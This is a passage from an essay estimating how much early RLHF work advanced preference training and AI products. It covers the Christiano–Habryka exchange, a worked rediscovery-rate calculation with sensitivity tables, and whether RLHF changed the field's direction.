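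The remaining question is who would have replaced OpenAI's safety researchers. Christiano was sure that somebody would use RLHF once it became valuable, and he named Schulman as a likely candidate. Schulman was an expert in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3, and Christiano believed he would have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was not an independent test because he also cared about safety and worked at the same company. Teams with no connection to Christiano would have impressed him more, and he noted that Anthropic was the only other company focused on building more capable AI that had set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that interval at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which helps his argument, though he overlooked DeepMind.

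Habryka also objected that safety researchers used to defend their work on RLHF by saying it might not happen without them, so they couldn't then dismiss its harms by saying it would have happened anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to happen, and that doing it early let people start sooner on harder safety problems. His position is coherent, but it means that the benefits and the harms both depend on how much later RLHF would otherwise have come. If the delay would have been short, doing RLHF early did little to hasten AI and also gave safety researchers little extra time with it.

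Unlike most people who estimate their own effect, Christiano was judging a harm that others accused him of causing, so self-serving error would make his figure too low. Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and a large effect would prove him right. Neither figure comes from an elicitation with several independent experts.

### Can the effects add up to more than the total?

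Christiano also objected to the $10 billion, asking how much of the investment in AI would be left for GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and better chips to explain if ChatGPT explained that much. He suspected that reasoning like Habryka's would produce effects that add up to far more than the total variation to be explained.

He later corrected himself. When influences are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, but their typical sizes do not add up to the typical size of the total:

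σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

Suppose investment typically varies by $100 billion around its expected level, and 100 independent influences each typically move it up or down by $10 billion. Their variances add up to 100 × 10² = 10,000, which equals 100². But the sizes of the 100 effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the typical variation, because in most years many of the influences cancel out.

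On this account, an influence of $10 billion explains only 1 per cent of the variance, which leaves plenty of room for ChatGPT among the other causes. The correction removes an objection to Habryka's figure but isn't evidence for it. It also assumes that the influences are independent, whereas ChatGPT's effect depended heavily on GPT-3 and on OpenAI's existence. Counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total because several causes are each necessary, as happened with the three members of Hale's team who each made a difference of four years.

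### A worked estimate for preference training

There is better evidence for how far OpenAI advanced preference training itself. Suppose the researchers who wrote the 2017 paper and their colleagues at OpenAI had spent 2017 to 2020 on other machine-learning problems. When would someone have published a large language model that people preferred because it was trained with a reward model fitted to human comparisons? This actually happened in September 2019.

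The arithmetic below is illustrative, and the adjustments are judgements that other people could reasonably make differently. It starts from the average rediscovery rate of 2.5 per cent a year that Clancy derived from studies of scooping.

| Finding | Adjustment | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average project | | 2.5% |
| Many groups already saw learning from preferences as an important problem | × 4 | 10% |
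| Other teams were combining human feedback with deep networks and with text | × 3 | 30% |
| No unconnected laboratory built RLHF for a large language model before ChatGPT | × ⅔ | 20% |
| From the second year, GPT-3 makes the method more useful | × 2 | 40% |

The first adjustment raises the rate to the 10 per cent that Clancy used as an illustration for ideas whose importance people can see. The third adjustment is deliberately small because the other laboratories had OpenAI's papers and little reason to repeat the work. The chance that no unconnected laboratory would succeed in three years is 34 per cent at a rate of 30 per cent, compared with 73 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent. That difference would justify a larger cut if the laboratories had been working in isolation.

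With a rate of 20 per cent in the first year and 40 per cent after that, the median delay is 1.9 years and the mean is 3.0. There is an 80 per cent chance that the delay is between about six months and five years. That range leaves out uncertainty about the rates themselves, so it helps to check how much the result changes if one of the judgements is different.

| Changed assumption | Median delay (years) | Mean delay (years) |
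|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| DeepMind and Anthropic count as independent, so the third adjustment becomes × 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3 makes no difference to the rate | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| The other teams' work on deep networks and text counts for nothing | 5.4 | 8.0 |

The early work seems to have advanced preference training by about two years, though anything from one year to five is easy to defend. The estimate depends most on how much weight to give the neighbouring work on games, translation and summaries. An estimator who counted the September 2019 summariser as the same result, and found that it was developed independently of the 2017 paper, would get a delay of zero. To narrow the range, one could ask the Darmstadt and Heidelberg researchers what they planned to do next and whether they would have had access to a large language model.

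The early work on RLHF advanced products less than it advanced research. Christiano thinks the best argument against his own impact is that most follow-up research on RLHF didn't work well until models were larger than GPT-3, so people could have waited. Even basic RLHF had few uses before GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, and OpenAI then took about 19 months to release InstructGPT. If another team had published the method in August 2021, when models of that quality were already available, and had also needed 19 months, its product would have come out in March 2023. That reduces the lead from 23 months for research to 14 months for products. The product lead would be even shorter if GPT-3's success had made companies hurry.

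A 14-month delay in RLHF products would have delayed AI as a whole by less than 14 months, because developers would have continued to train larger models and some would have sold chatbots that learned by imitation. A delay of weeks seems more plausible than one of days or many months, but this conclusion is much weaker than the one about preference training because it depends on how investors and rival companies would have behaved.

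### Did it change the field's direction?

The best argument that RLHF redirected the field rests on what came after it. Lambert expects people to see RLHF as what led companies to invest in reinforcement learning for large language models, and says that training with verifiable rewards builds extensively on its ideas and infrastructure. DeepSeek used only about 5 per cent as much computing time on reinforcement learning for R1 as on the base model's initial training, and the share at leading laboratories has grown since. If companies had settled on imitation in 2022, they might have hired different people, built different software and reached reasoning models by another route, or much later.

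The case against it is that starting with imitation seems to lead to the same methods. Many open-source developers began that way in 2023, training small models on ChatGPT's answers. By the end of that year they were adding preference training because it gave better results, and later they added verifiable rewards. They had seen OpenAI succeed, so this is not a clean test of convergence. But verifiable rewards don't need human preferences, and anyone with a capable model and a set of maths problems had a reason to try them.

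Companies change their training methods with almost every generation of models, and Lambert finds that recipes now vary more than before. A laboratory could drop preference training without waiting for its rivals or retraining its customers. Laboratories that keep it do so mainly because it still helps, not because OpenAI chose it first. For the methods of training language models, the persistence of preference training therefore also fits a speed-up better than a redirection.

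AI safety research is more likely to show a lasting change. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many who worked on safety, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. Much of the field has since studied how to make such judgements reliable, including when a system's work is too difficult for people to check. Without the early results, more safety researchers might have kept looking for formal definitions of what people value. But developers would still have needed to make chatbots that pleased users, and researchers would have found many of the same problems by about 2023 when those chatbots failed. Grant applications and workshop programmes from 2015 to 2019 would show whether safety researchers outside OpenAI and DeepMind were already moving towards human feedback.
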